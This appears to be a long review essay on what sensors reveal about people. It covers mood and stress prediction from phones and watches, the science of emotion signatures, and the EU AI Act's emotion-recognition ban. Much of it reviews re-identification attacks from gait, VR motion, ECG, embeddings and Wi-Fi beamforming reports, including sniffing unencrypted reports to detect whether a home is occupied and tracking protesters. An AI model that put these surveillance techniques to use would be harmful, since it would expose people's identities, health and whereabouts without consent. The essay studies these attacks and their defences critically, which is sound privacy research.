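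The labels are also uncertain. Most of these studies define depression by a questionnaire, so the models learn to predict how people answer it. A cut-off can put people with nearly identical answers into opposite groups. Terhorst and colleagues avoided this by predicting the severity score. Among 107 people, phone data explained 20% of the variation in scores, and short mood ratings given during the day explained 35%. Both figures would probably be lower for new people, because the researchers chose the inputs and measured the fit on the same participants.

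Finally, a model can learn to identify people instead of detecting how they feel. With ten records per student, a simple model in the GLOBEM study picked the right student out of 534 in 87% of cases, compared with 0.2% by guessing. A model that identifies people can score well on people in its training data, as in the walking-speed example from Saeb and colleagues. Across years, Xu and colleagues' best AUC was 0.62 when they trained and tested on the same students, and 0.54 with different students. They attribute the difference to habits that persist from year to year, but some of it may come from recognising students who were already depressed the year before.

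### Mood from one day to the next

Depression lasts for weeks or months, so a model that identifies depressed people may be useless for telling a patient's good days from bad ones. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* (Leimhofer, 2026) studied this in adults with recurrent depression for up to a year. Every evening, the patients rated their low mood and loss of interest from 0 to 10 each, for a total of up to 20. Each of the 11 patients with enough data had their own models, trained on at least 60 days and tested on the following weeks. The baseline prediction was always the patient's average rating from the training period.

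Linear models beat guessing the patient's average for 8 of the 11 patients. Models built from decision trees also succeeded for 8, though not the same 8. Most gains were tiny. Among the linear successes, the median reduction in error was about 0.12 points on the 20-point scale, and the largest was 1.23. The study's registered plan had required models to explain at least 30% of the variation with an average error below one point. No patient's models met both conditions, so the researchers switched to testing whether a model beat the patient's average. They report the change openly, but a model can pass the new test without being accurate enough to be useful.

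Not all of the 130 inputs were passive sensor data. They included the sound of short voice recordings that patients made on request, the day of the week and the number of days since the study began. If a patient slowly recovers, a prediction based only on elapsed time can be more accurate than one based on the average of the earlier, worse months. For four patients, gaps in the data improved the prediction. People may stop wearing the watch when they withdraw from other things, so switching a sensor off can also reveal something about them.

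*From Detection to Forecasting* (Gala, Sprigler and colleagues, 2026) compares personalized models with models trained only on other people. It uses data from the College Experience Study, which followed 215 Dartmouth College students from 2017 to 2022 and asked them every week about anxiety and depression. For the 121 students with the longest records, the models forecast whether the next answers would fall in the normal, mild, moderate or severe range. The best model trained only on other students was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the best model adapted to the individual and 74.4% for the best model trained only on a student's own history.

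Because 63% of the answers were in the normal range, always forecasting "normal" would be right about 63% of the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look beside AUCs near 0.5. The inputs also included the student's own questionnaire answers from the previous four weeks, which gave even the population model a personal baseline and may be why further personalisation added nothing. That model identified only 32% of the severe cases. In the models trained on single students, accuracy fell sharply as a student's answers varied more (correlations between −0.85 and −0.89), so the forecasts were most accurate for students whose condition barely changed, where they are of little use for deciding when to step in.

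### Would millions of people help?

SensorFM's AUCs of 0.73 for depression and 0.70 for anxiety are well above anything Xu and colleagues achieved on an unseen dataset. Its five million wearers presumably included shift workers and pensioners as well as students, so it was trained on far more kinds of routine, which might reduce the first of the problems above.

SensorFM does not solve the problem of labels. Its depression predictor still learned from the questionnaire answers of a few thousand volunteers, and Google tested it only on other volunteers from the same study. That is a limitation because Xu and colleagues' detectors did better within a dataset than across datasets. Labelling many people is not enough either, since Müller and colleagues had labels for 5,262 people and got an AUC of only 0.57. SensorFM's advantage could come from its pretraining or from pulse and sleep data that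 GPS does not provide, and the published results do not separate the two. A fairer comparison would apply the predictor, without refitting, to people in another country wearing another brand of watch.

### What a stress score measures

Physiological arousal can change within seconds, and a watch can measure it more directly than mood. Garmin's watches combine heart rate, its variability and movement into a "stress" score between 0 and 100, updated every three minutes. The exact formula is secret. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (2025), compared this score with what wearers said. Students in the Netherlands wore the watch for three months and rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7 four times a day. For the 730 students with enough data, the researchers fitted the model

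*y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + (*b* + *u*ᵢ)(*x*ᵢₜ − *x̄*ᵢ) + *c x̄*ᵢ + time of day + error

where *y*ᵢₜ is the watch's score for student *i* at time *t*, *x*ᵢₜ the student's rating and *x̄*ᵢ that student's average rating. The coefficient *b* measures whether the score rises when a student feels more stressed than usual, and *u*ᵢ lets this link differ between students.

When students rated their stress one step higher, their watch score was on average about half a point higher on the 100-point scale (*b* = 0.49). In standardised units the link was 0.026, so the ratings accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in the score. Time of day mattered far more, with scores about 19 points higher at midday than in the morning. The link also varied widely between students. If it follows a bell curve, the watch score fell as self-rated stress rose for about 35% of them. Averaging the watch data over periods from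 15 minutes to four hours gave similar results.

The watch's data matched people's own ratings more closely for sleep. The standardised association between hours of sleep and the next morning's rating of sleep quality was 0.26. The association between tiredness and Garmin's "body battery", which is supposed to fall as people tire, was −0.08.

One likely reason for the poor result on stress is that excitement also raises the heart rate. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a 2026 review, describes one study in which Garmin's stress score rose with positive moods but not with tense, negative ones, and another in which it barely predicted self-reported stress. *Can heart rate variability data from the Apple Watch electrocardiogram quantify stress?* also found only very weak correlations between these data and stress questionnaires in 36 people.

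Garmin's product design may also affect the scores. About 57% of scores in the Dutch data fell between 0 and 25, Garmin's range for rest, and the distribution breaks sharply at 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that Garmin may not want to tell its customers too often that they are stressed. The self-reports were also limited because they relied on a single question. The average answer was only 2.4, and the study excluded students with moderate or severe depression, so there was little severe stress to detect. Even so, in comments published by Leiden University (2025), one of the researchers questions the habit of calling wearable data "objective". The score may be a fair measure of bodily strain and could help predict other outcomes, but a manager could not use it to find out which employees feel stressed.

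### Do emotions have bodily signatures?

A model can infer anger or fear from a pulse only if the body responds to each emotion in a recognisable way. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel et al., 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies that induced emotions in healthy adults and measured responses such as heart rate and skin conductance. Many measures rose, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses to the same emotion also varied widely, and the method of inducing it, such as a film or an imagined scene, explained little of the variation. Siegel and colleagues conclude that a word like "fear" covers many different episodes, which need not share a bodily signature. Some people, for instance, enjoy the fear they feel on a roller coaster.

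The argument over whether each emotion has its own signature is much older than wearables. A 2011 meta-analysis by Lench, Flores and Bench claimed to find support for distinct emotions, and *The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2013) disputed it. Part of the disagreement is about what would count as a signature. Average heart rate could differ between anger and sadness and still not show which one a particular person is feeling, just as group differences in autism research rarely show whether a particular person is autistic.

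*Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* provides some evidence, however, that bodily responses differ between emotions. Healthy older adults watched short videos meant to evoke five emotions, and some recurring patterns in their bodily responses appeared more often during certain videos. But everyone saw the videos in the same order, so fatigue may explain part of the result, and a pattern that is more common during one emotion is still far from a signature that identifies it.

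Other researchers have trained classifiers that can tell emotions apart in laboratory data. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* questions what this proves. Experimenters usually pick films or music that separate the emotions as clearly as possible and give the algorithm the labels, so it may succeed by finding any difference between the films or pieces of music. A model might still learn one person's reactions in familiar situations, but a product that must work on strangers needs responses that people share.

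### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work and school

The European Union cited doubts about the science as one reason for restricting such products. Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble says that these systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and generalise poorly, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It also cites the power that employers and schools hold over the people they would monitor, a concern that would remain even if better models reduced the scientific doubts.

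The preamble lists happiness, anger and shame among the emotions but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so the ban does not cover software that warns pilots when they are tired. A stress score is harder to classify. Siepe and colleagues' results suggest that it measures a physical state, but an employer would probably want it as a guide to how staff feel. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, neither exception covers general monitoring of stress at work or systems that detect burnout or depression in staff or students.

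The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include heart rate, voice and typing rhythm, but not the content of a message. It is less clear whether location records count as biometric data, so an employer might argue that the ban doesn't cover a mood detector that uses GPS.

The ban has applied since February 2025. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement of the Act's prohibitions would begin on 2 August 2026, and that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor would share responsibility for it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the same maximum fine for the newest prohibition, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

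Outside work and education, companies may still use AI to infer emotions, such as those of customers in a shop, from biometric data. The Act classifies such systems as high-risk, so their makers will have to test and document them. But the EU has postponed rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and the law is expected to take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Act's transparency rules, in force since August 2026, already require organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it.

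## Recognising people by their recorded movement and heartbeat

Identity is much easier to infer than depression because a person's height, stride and heart anatomy hardly change from week to week, while their mood can change within a day. A recording without a name can identify someone, like a fingerprint, if it contains something that varies more between people than between recordings of the same person.

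Recordings of movement and heartbeat contain several traits that can help identify a person. Leg length, weight and habit shape a person's gait, which a wrist sensor detects from the swing of the arm. The heart's anatomy and the path of its electrical signal give a person's heartbeat a characteristic shape on an electrocardiogram (ECG). People also differ in when they get up, commute and sit down. A virtual reality headset and its hand controllers reveal height and arm length, and record how early and how sharply a player swings at an approaching object.

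*Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu, 2025) describes how to identify people from the way they walk. The software searches a week of wrist readings, taken 80 times a second, for stretches of walking. It combines the three axes into one magnitude, so the result doesn't change if the sensor slips round the wrist. Then it pairs each reading with the one 0.15 seconds earlier and plots the pair as a point on a 12-by-12 grid. It counts the points in each cell and repeats the process for delays of 0.30 and 0.45 seconds, which gives 3 × 144 = 432 numbers for every second of walking. A separate classifier for each participant learns to tell that person's numbers from everyone else's.

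An earlier version of the method recognised everyone in a group of 32 and 98% of a group of 153. Accuracy in the larger group was only 54% when the training and test data were at least a week apart. The 2025 study used three minutes of everyday walking from each of up to 13,367 participants in a US health survey. The best model ranked the right person in the top 1% of its guesses 96% of the time, which in a group of 13,367 means a shortlist of about 134 people.

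### One comparison or a million

How impressive a recognition rate is depends on the task. A watch that checks whether its owner is still wearing it performs verification. This is the task in *Know Me by My Pulse* (2025), which uses the wrist pulse sensor. The watch compares the new recording with a single stored profile and accepts it if the two are similar enough. It may reject the owner or accept a stranger, but neither error becomes more likely as more people own watches.

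In closed-set identification, the system picks the best match, however poor, from a set of candidates known to include the right person. It never has to determine whether the person is missing from the set. With *N* candidates, a random guess is right 1/*N* of the time, so a 50% success rate is no better than chance with two candidates but 25,000 times better than chance with 50,000.

In an open-set search, the person may not be in the database, so the system needs a threshold below which it reports no match. Each additional person in the database adds another chance of a false match. Someone trying to identify the person behind an anonymous recording usually has to do this kind of search, which is harder than searching a database known to include the person.

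In a 2023 review of wearable studies in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Chikwetu and colleagues found that models identified people correctly in 86% to 100% of cases, but most of the studies had fewer than 100 participants, so the models had few people to tell apart. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, a later review, also reports consistently high accuracy and adds that small fragments of data can be enough to identify someone. Neither finding shows how well the same methods would work on the population of a city.

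### Fourteen thousand people in a health survey

Na, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, studied a much larger group of 14,451 participants in the US national health survey who had worn a motion sensor on the hip for a week between 2003 and 2006. The researchers added up each person's movement over 20-minute periods. They trained a matcher on the data from Monday to Wednesday, labelled with record numbers, then tested whether it could find the right record number for each person's Thursday and Friday data.

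The matcher also used each person's age, sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. It handled adults and children separately within each of the two survey rounds, so each search covered at most 4,765 people. These results come from the better of two algorithms on the 2003–2004 round. Results for the later round were within three percentage points.

| What the matcher received | Adults matched | Children matched |
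|---|---|---|
| Six demographic facts | 81.1% | 61.6% |
| Movement per 20 minutes | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Both | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| Movement per day | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Demographic facts and movement per day | 87.0% | 70.2% |

The figures usually cited from this study, about 95% of adults and 80% of children matched (the paper's own rounding), therefore depend mainly on the demographic facts. Movement alone matched 280 of 4,720 adults. Guessing would have matched one, so the movement data do contain some identifying information, but not much.

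Movement data that identifies people only weakly can still help distinguish between a few people with the same demographics. The researchers built a separate classifier for each combination of the six facts, so the movement data only had to separate the few people who shared all six. In effect, they identified nearly three quarters of the adults whom demographics alone could not. The same method would do much worse across the whole US population, where far more people share each combination.

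Na and colleagues were concerned about an employer that knows its staff's names and demographic details and collects their activity data through a wellness programme. A health network then gives the employer "anonymous" medical records that include the same kinds of data. Each match attaches a name to a medical record, using only information that HIPAA's list of identifiers doesn't require the network to remove. The study design made matching easier in one respect, because both sets of data came from the same week. When a fifth of the people in each set were missing from the other, accuracy among adults was still 90.5%, though the researchers expect it to fall substantially as the overlap shrinks.

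### Fifty-five thousand players of one game

Motion data alone reveal much more when the sensors are precise and everyone is doing the same thing. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a game of slicing approaching blocks in time to music. The players had uploaded 2.7 million recordings to a public leaderboard, which uses them to check scores.

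For each block, the researchers summarised the position and rotation of the head and both hands during the second before the cut and the second after it. They added 22 facts about the block and the cut, for 232 numbers in all. They trained the model on five minutes of play per person, then tested whether it could identify the players in other sessions, almost always from a different day.

With two seconds of motion, the model picked the right player out of 55,541 about 48% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% with ten seconds, 93% with one minute and 94% with 100 seconds. A random guess would be right 0.002% of the time.

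Much of the identifying information comes from body size. Singling out one of 55,541 people takes log₂ 55,541 ≈ 15.8 bits, or about 16 yes-or-no questions. Eight measurements that mostly reflect height and arm length supplied about 12 bits, enough to separate some 4,000 people. The rest had to come from how people move. Players with more than 100 recordings were identifiable over 99.5% of the time. Nair and colleagues suggest that practice makes a player's reactions more consistent, which would make skilled players easier to recognise.

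The test was a closed set, so the model only had to identify players it had been trained on. It also used a game that gives everyone the same kind of task. In a trial with 500 players, though, a model using only general motion statistics, with no information about the game's blocks, still identified 96.6% of them. This suggests that motion data from other applications would also identify people, at least in smaller groups.

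### Searching for someone who may not be there

In *WristPrint*, Saleheen, Ullah and colleagues (2021) tested an open-set search using data from 353 employees in many kinds of job, who wore a wrist sensor for ten weeks. The database contained 226 of them, and the model had to identify these people and classify the others as absent.

Its training follows directly from what makes a fingerprint. Besides the usual penalty for naming the wrong person, the model minimises

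*C* − *D* + *αC*

where *C* is the spread of one person's recordings, *D* the distance to the nearest other person and *α* a constant. As in Apple's contrastive training, each person's recordings end up close together, and here that leaves room between the known people for strangers.

The paper's headline is a re-identification risk of 96% from one day of data. This is not the share of people the model finds. It is

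*R* = TMR × *ρ* + (1 − FAR) × (1 − *ρ*)

where TMR, the true matching rate, is the share of people in the database whom the model identifies correctly, FAR, the false acceptance rate, is the share of strangers it wrongly matches, and *ρ* is the chance that a person is in the database. Correctly answering "not present" thus counts towards the risk. The researchers also reached the figure for a full day indirectly, by converting all of a wearer's activities into an equivalent 150 minutes of walking. The directly measured results are more informative. From an hour of walking, the model found 94% of the people in the database and wrongly matched 1.75% of strangers. In a separate study's data from 25 people, it wrongly matched 1.02%.

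Heartbeats have produced weaker results in this kind of test. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, reached 85% accuracy among 109 people, some of whom were missing from the reference data. Their model failed to identify 12.8% of the people in the reference data and wrongly matched 15.6% of the others to someone in it. It used eight-second segments, so comparing it with results from an hour of walking is unfair. But the recordings came from several databases with different equipment and different heart conditions, and the model may have used those differences as well as the heartbeats. Many ECG collections are freely available online. According to Hallaj and colleagues, institutions publish them on the assumption that nobody is likely to link them to a person, although studies have recognised people by their ECG since 2001,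 with accuracy between 75% and 100% depending on the device, the length of the recording and the time between recordings.

### What happens in a database of a million

Saleheen and colleagues estimate from the statistical spread of their model's features that the way people walk could distinguish 7.2 × 10¹⁶ people, about nine million times the world's population. Their error rate suggests a far lower limit. If a stranger has a 1.75% chance of being wrongly matched to someone among 226 people, and the comparisons are independent, each comparison has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of producing a false match.

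Suppose it is 1 in 10,000. A search among a million people then returns about

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

wrong candidates. If the right person is in the database, the model will probably find them too, but as one name among about a hundred. The chance that a randomly chosen name from the list is correct is below 1%, even though the system that produced it makes an error in only 0.01% of comparisons.

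If the searcher also knows that the person lives in an area with 1,000 residents, only those residents remain as candidates. At the same error rate, they produce an average of 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 wrong matches, whether the full database covers a city or a country. If the model finds 94% of the people it should, correct matches now outnumber wrong ones by about nine to one.

A person's home area is easy to find, since an account may contain a postcode and GPS traces can reveal an address or even a name. Such a clue narrows the search most when it is largely unrelated to the fingerprint. Knowing that the person is elderly would rule out fewer wrong candidates than the share of elderly people suggests, because people with a similar gait are likely to be elderly too. If the person does not live in the area, the search still has a nearly 10% chance of naming an innocent resident.

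### Embeddings as identifiers

A company that deletes raw recordings and keeps only embeddings may still hold fingerprints. Apple's behaviour model, for example, learns by recognising people.

*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) tested whether people can be identified from the embeddings that several foundation models produce from brain-wave recordings. The attacker averages the stored embeddings of each known person, then matches a new embedding to the person whose average is nearest. This linked 95% of recordings to the right person with one version of a model called BIOT, but only 47% with another model. In a test with a time gap between recordings, the rate was 82%, compared with 92% without one. The attack requires stored embeddings of the candidates, which a service with registered users would have and an outsider might not.

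Making the embedding smaller does not reliably prevent identification. In *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026), an eye-movement embedding of only eight numbers still identified people 78.6% of the time. But the study had no separate sessions for each person, so the model might have recognised something about one recording, such as how the headset sat that day. The paper therefore does not present the result as proof of a lasting identifier.

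Developers sometimes use the word "privacy" to mean only that the raw signal stays hidden. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Biosignal Fingerprinting*, compare their embeddings of pulse and ECG signals to a biometric fingerprint, but also call them privacy-preserving because using them does not expose the raw waveform. The brain-wave results suggest that hiding the waveform may do little to stop someone from identifying the person it came from.

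Sharing a trained model instead of data creates a different risk. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) examines attacks that try to determine whether a particular ECG was in a model's training data. If all the training data came from patients with one disease, confirming that a person's ECG was included would reveal that they have the disease.

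### Who can obtain the recordings

An attacker who receives the data in the ordinary course of events can carry out any of these attacks without breaking into a computer. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 papers on motion data from virtual and augmented reality headsets and sorted the possible attackers by their access.

The device maker gets the best data, before any protective software can alter them, and may control whether such software runs. But it is an identifiable company that regulators and customers can hold to account. Apps receive a live stream through the headset's programming interface, and another player can film someone's avatar and reconstruct the movements from the video. Both are hard to trace, although an app may receive only some of the data and a video may be short or partly obscured. Anyone can download recordings from public datasets and leaderboards,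 often without leaving a trace, but they get only what the publisher kept. *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (Ibragimov and Ragan, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 players have uploaded recordings to the Beat Saber leaderboard. Someone who had an older recording of one of these players could recognise them even under a new username and avatar.

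The review also found that researchers often test defences in ways that make the defences hard to compare. In the 50 papers on defences, the number of participants ranged up to 56,082, but the median was 61. Since it is harder to identify someone in a larger group, a defence can look effective because the researchers tested it on more people. Ibragimov and colleagues recommend reporting results for several group sizes, which only one paper in their collection did.

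A more serious weakness is that in 26 of the 50 papers, researchers tested the defence only against an attacker who did not know about it. In 11 others, they tested only against an attacker who adapted to the defence, for instance by training on altered recordings, and in five they tested against both. Where researchers have compared the two, the adaptive attacker has consistently done better. An attacker can also switch to another sensor, such as head movement when the defence covers only the eyes.

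Models in recognition studies may also be identifying people partly by their devices. Every accelerometer has small calibration errors, and an earlier experiment that Saleheen and colleagues describe identified 53% of phones from these errors alone. Each participant in the WristPrint study wore the same device throughout, so the researchers do not know how well the model would recognise someone wearing a new one. Reliance on the device would matter to an attacker only once the owner replaced it.

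### What the defences cost

The simplest defences for headset recordings alter each recorded position *x*ₜ. A leaderboard's operator could add random noise (*x*ₜ + *ε*ₜ), replace each position with the average of the last *K* positions, or hold one position for *K* frames, which makes the motion jerky.

All three leave a player's average head height almost unchanged. If the noise moves each reading by about 10 cm, independently in each frame, averaging a minute of readings at 60 frames per second cuts the error by a factor of √3,600 = 60, to less than 2 mm. An attacker who expects the noise can therefore recover one of the most useful features in the Beat Saber model, even though viewers see a badly shaking avatar.

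Researchers usually measure how disruptive such changes are by the distance between the original and altered positions. Ibragimov and Ragan asked 286 people, mostly young computer science students, to watch recordings altered by an average of 1 to 11 cm. Distance explained less than 1% of the variation in how acceptable each participant found the different versions, while their ratings of precision, timing, remaining privacy risk and trust explained 37.5%. Some of that link is to be expected, since people who say they trust a system will usually also say they would use it. Still, it suggests that developers can't judge a defence by distance alone. The participants only watched the recordings, so the study does not show what it would be like to play with such a defence switched on.

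Masking is more selective, because it can remove one trait from sensor data while keeping another. *CLOAK* does this by rewriting the data with a generative model. On phone motion data from 24 people, masking reduced a classifier's accuracy at recognising activity only from 97.5% to 97.2%, but reduced its accuracy at recognising gender from about 94% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The researchers then trained new classifiers to recognise gender from masked data labelled with the correct answers, and these reached only 54% and 57%.

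This is good evidence that the defence can withstand an attacker who adapts, but the figures apply to single short segments of motion. If errors on different segments were independent, a majority vote over 101 segments would raise accuracy from 57% to about 92%. The real gain would be smaller, because a classifier that misjudges a person's gait once will probably misjudge it again. Hiding gender also doesn't necessarily hide identity, which the researchers tested only on speech. Recognition of 60 speakers fell almost to chance in that test, but the attacker had not trained on masked data.

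Masking a private trait reduces accuracy on a useful one more when the two are closely linked. *CLOAK* tested this on another set of phone data by masking gender while trying to preserve activity and body weight. Accuracy for weight fell from 92% to 80%, and a classifier could still recognise gender 59% of the time.

Aggregation removes detail instead of disguising it. In the health survey, replacing 20-minute totals with daily ones cut matching by movement alone from 5.9% of adults to 0.2%. It also removed the pattern of activity within each day, which is part of what makes such data useful for predicting health. Yet when the matcher had the six demographic facts as well as the daily totals, it still found 87% of adults. Withholding four of those facts reduced matching far more, to 32% with only age, sex and the detailed movement data. Na and colleagues recommend combining the data of many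 people with different demographics, which protects individuals much better but makes the data unusable for giving any one of them health advice.

None of these methods protects wearers from a device maker that keeps the original signal. To prevent that, wearers would have to change what the sensor records, for example by covering an eye tracker or wearing shoes that alter their gait. This can be uncomfortable and make the device work less well, and only three of the 50 defence papers in the headset review studied this approach.

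## Recognising people by Wi-Fi signals

A person's body weakens and reflects the radio signals around it, even if they aren't carrying a phone or watch. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) tested whether these disturbances can identify a person. From a few seconds of walking, the model picked the right person out of 161 in 99.5% of cases. The researchers, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, presented the study at CCS, a major computer security conference.

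### What devices tell the router

The data come from a feature meant to make Wi-Fi faster. A router with several antennas can adjust their signals so that the waves reinforce each other at a particular device, a technique called beamforming. The best adjustment depends on the walls, furniture and people in between, so the router regularly sends a known test signal. Each device compares the signal it receives with the one the router sent, and reports back how it changed on the way.

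In simplified form, the device receives

*y* = *Hx* + noise

where *x* is the test signal and the matrix *H* describes how the surroundings weaken and delay it between each pair of antennas. The device splits the matrix into three factors, *H* = *UΣV*†, of which *V* contains what the router needs for steering. It compresses *V* into a list of angles and sends them back. A person walking through the room changes *H*, and therefore the angles.

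Older sensing systems use *H* itself, known as channel state information. Network cards don't normally expose it, so researchers need one of a few models of card with modified firmware. Each card also measures only the path between the router and itself. Beamforming reports, by contrast, are sent unencrypted, so ordinary Wi-Fi hardware within range can pick up the reports of every device on a network without the password. Todt and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that fewer than 6% of Wi-Fi devices in use give access to channel state information, while over half support beamforming reports.

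### Forty walks in one visit

In November 2024, 197 people from a student panel walked back and forth through a laboratory while equipment at four positions recorded beamforming reports and channel state information. Each person did 40 walks at a normal pace, 20 with a backpack, 20 with a crate of bottles, 20 through a turnstile and 20 in a hurry. Because of technical problems, the beamforming reports were usable for only 161 people and the channel state information for 170.

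An average walk produced 40 reports of 740 numbers each. The researchers trained a standard neural network on a random 80% of the normal walks and tested it on the rest, repeating this with five different splits. The network was 99.5% accurate, or about six mistakes in 1,260 test walks. Guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

The same type of network reached only 82.4% with channel state information, even though a device calculates its report from that information. Todt and colleagues suggest that the compression filters out noise and that the reports capture more spatial detail. But a network designed for channel state information did about as well as BFId, so the main advantage of the reports is that they are easier to get and use.

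A neural network trained only on normal walks still recognised people reliably from beamforming reports when they carried a backpack or a crate, hurried, or used the turnstile. With channel state information, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% for the backpack and the crate, and to about 10% for hurrying and the turnstile.

Viewing angle mattered far more. The network worked well when trained and tested at the same position, and this held for all four positions, including one in the neighbouring room. But when the researchers trained it at one position and tested it at another, it was usually right less than 5% of the time. The best result, just over 25%, came from two positions that differed only in height. The network evidently learns how a person disturbs one particular radio path, rather than a general description of their gait. Moving a phone to another table would therefore probably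 give the network an unfamiliar path, though this is not a problem for a television, which stays in place.

### Three months later

Each person's training and test walks came from the same visit, in the same clothes and room. To check that the network was not just recognising the visit, Todt and colleagues gave it recordings of the empty room from just before each participant entered. The network matched these recordings to the participant before or after in only 2.3% of cases, close to chance. The network therefore probably didn't identify people by slow changes in the equipment, but this test can't show whether it relied on their shoes.

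In *MultiGait*, Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026) tested whether systems could recognise people across separate visits, which is harder than recognising them within one. They recorded 199 people with eight kinds of sensor, including cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and both forms of Wi-Fi data. They invited everyone back in February and March 2025, and 64 people came at least once more. Within a single visit, the best systems exceeded 99% accuracy for every sensor except radar. When the test walks came from a visit not included in the training data, Wi-Fi recognition was not significantly better than chance.

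So the 99.5% shows that Wi-Fi can match walks recorded within the same hour, but not that it can recognise someone months later. Cameras and lidar still identified most people correctly across visits, though never with more than 80% accuracy, so the participants remained recognisable. *MultiGait* suggests that the neural networks trained on Wi-Fi data may fail to distinguish features of the person from features of the particular visit. It proposes training methods that compare recordings with each other, as Apple's contrastive training does, but acknowledges that the signals may contain too little information that stays stable between visits.

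Several other conditions remain untested. BFId always names someone from its training data (a closed candidate set), so the study does not show how often it would mistake a stranger for one of them. Both studies recorded one person at a time. In a crowd, the reflections add up,

*H* = *H*(room) + *H*(person 1) + *H*(person 2) + …

and a report describes only the total. Neither study measured the effect of moving the furniture, and Todt, Morsbach and Strufe list changing objects and interference from other networks as open questions. Since a new viewing angle defeats the network, a wardrobe in a new place might too.

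The laboratory conditions were also favourable in smaller ways. Participants wore no loose clothing or high heels, and the researchers tuned the network traffic to produce frequent reports. The frequent reports seem unimportant, because accuracy barely fell when the researchers discarded many of them.

### Enrolment without asking

A system can recognise only people it has already recorded, but Todt and colleagues argue that the recording can happen unnoticed. Even people who avoid streets with cameras have no reason to avoid a café with Wi-Fi. In their example, someone controls a device within range of the Wi-Fi in a café on the way to a protest. On ordinary days, the device records people passing, and the phones they carry identify them. On the day of the protest, they leave their phones at home, as civil rights groups often advise, but the system recognises them by their walk. Names are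 not even necessary, because the police could wait for the same people to pass the café again.

This answers the objection about enrolment well, but the plan requires matching people across days, which Wi-Fi recognition failed to do in the later test. The existing results better support a more limited use, such as recognising that a person leaving a building is the one who entered an hour earlier, provided both walks cross the same radio path.

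### Is anyone home?

Detecting someone's presence is much easier than identifying them, and it requires no earlier recording of the person. In *Lend Me Your Beam*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025, Xiao, Chen and colleagues tried to detect from outside a building whether anyone was in it. They used beamforming reports from eight router models in nine layouts, with eight volunteers as occupants. A moving person makes the reports vary strongly, and the breathing of someone sitting still produces a faint rhythm in them.

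From 30 seconds of data, the system detected an occupant in 82.7% of cases and correctly reported an empty building in 96.7%. In a test with one router, it still worked from 20 metres away. A comparison system based on channel state information did no better than guessing at five metres, because walls and distance ruin measurements of the radio wave itself. A beamforming report is a digital message about conditions inside the building, so its content stays intact as long as a receiver can pick it up.

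A burglar would care how often an "empty" reading is wrong. If a home is empty 30% of the time, these error rates mean that someone is there about 29% of the times the system reports nobody. That is still better for the burglar than choosing a moment at random, when someone would be there 70% of the time.

Recognising what people are doing is harder than detecting their presence but easier than identifying them. On the *MultiGait* data, a network distinguishing four ways of walking was right 65% to 82% of the time for people in its training data, but only 34% to 39% for others, compared with 25% by guessing. However, the researchers had built that network to identify people. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) describes BeamLens, a system that first learns from unlabelled reports how bodies move. Its accuracy fell only from 90.2% to 87.2% for people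 not in its training data. This early result comes from eight participants, but it suggests that a system could follow a stranger's movements without being able to recognise the stranger.

Xiao and colleagues also built a defence. The router multiplies its test signal by a secret random matrix *Q*, which changes each time. Devices measure *HQ* instead of *H* and send back scrambled reports, which the router can unscramble because it knows *Q*. This reduced the accuracy of occupancy detection from 89.7% to about 51%, and in simulations it hardly affected connection speed. Phones and televisions would need no changes, whereas encrypting the reports would require updates to billions of devices. However, the scrambling does not protect people from whoever controls the router.

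### Motion sensing from the internet provider

In many homes, the internet provider supplies the router. In August 2026, the US provider Comcast began bringing its WiFi Motion feature to tens of millions of routers, according to *Comcast turns millions of routers into motion detectors* (Stan, 2026). The feature detects disturbances in the signal between the router and connected devices. *Comcast Adds Intrusive Motion Sensing to Wi-Fi Routers* (Guy, 2026) notes that customers have to switch it on.

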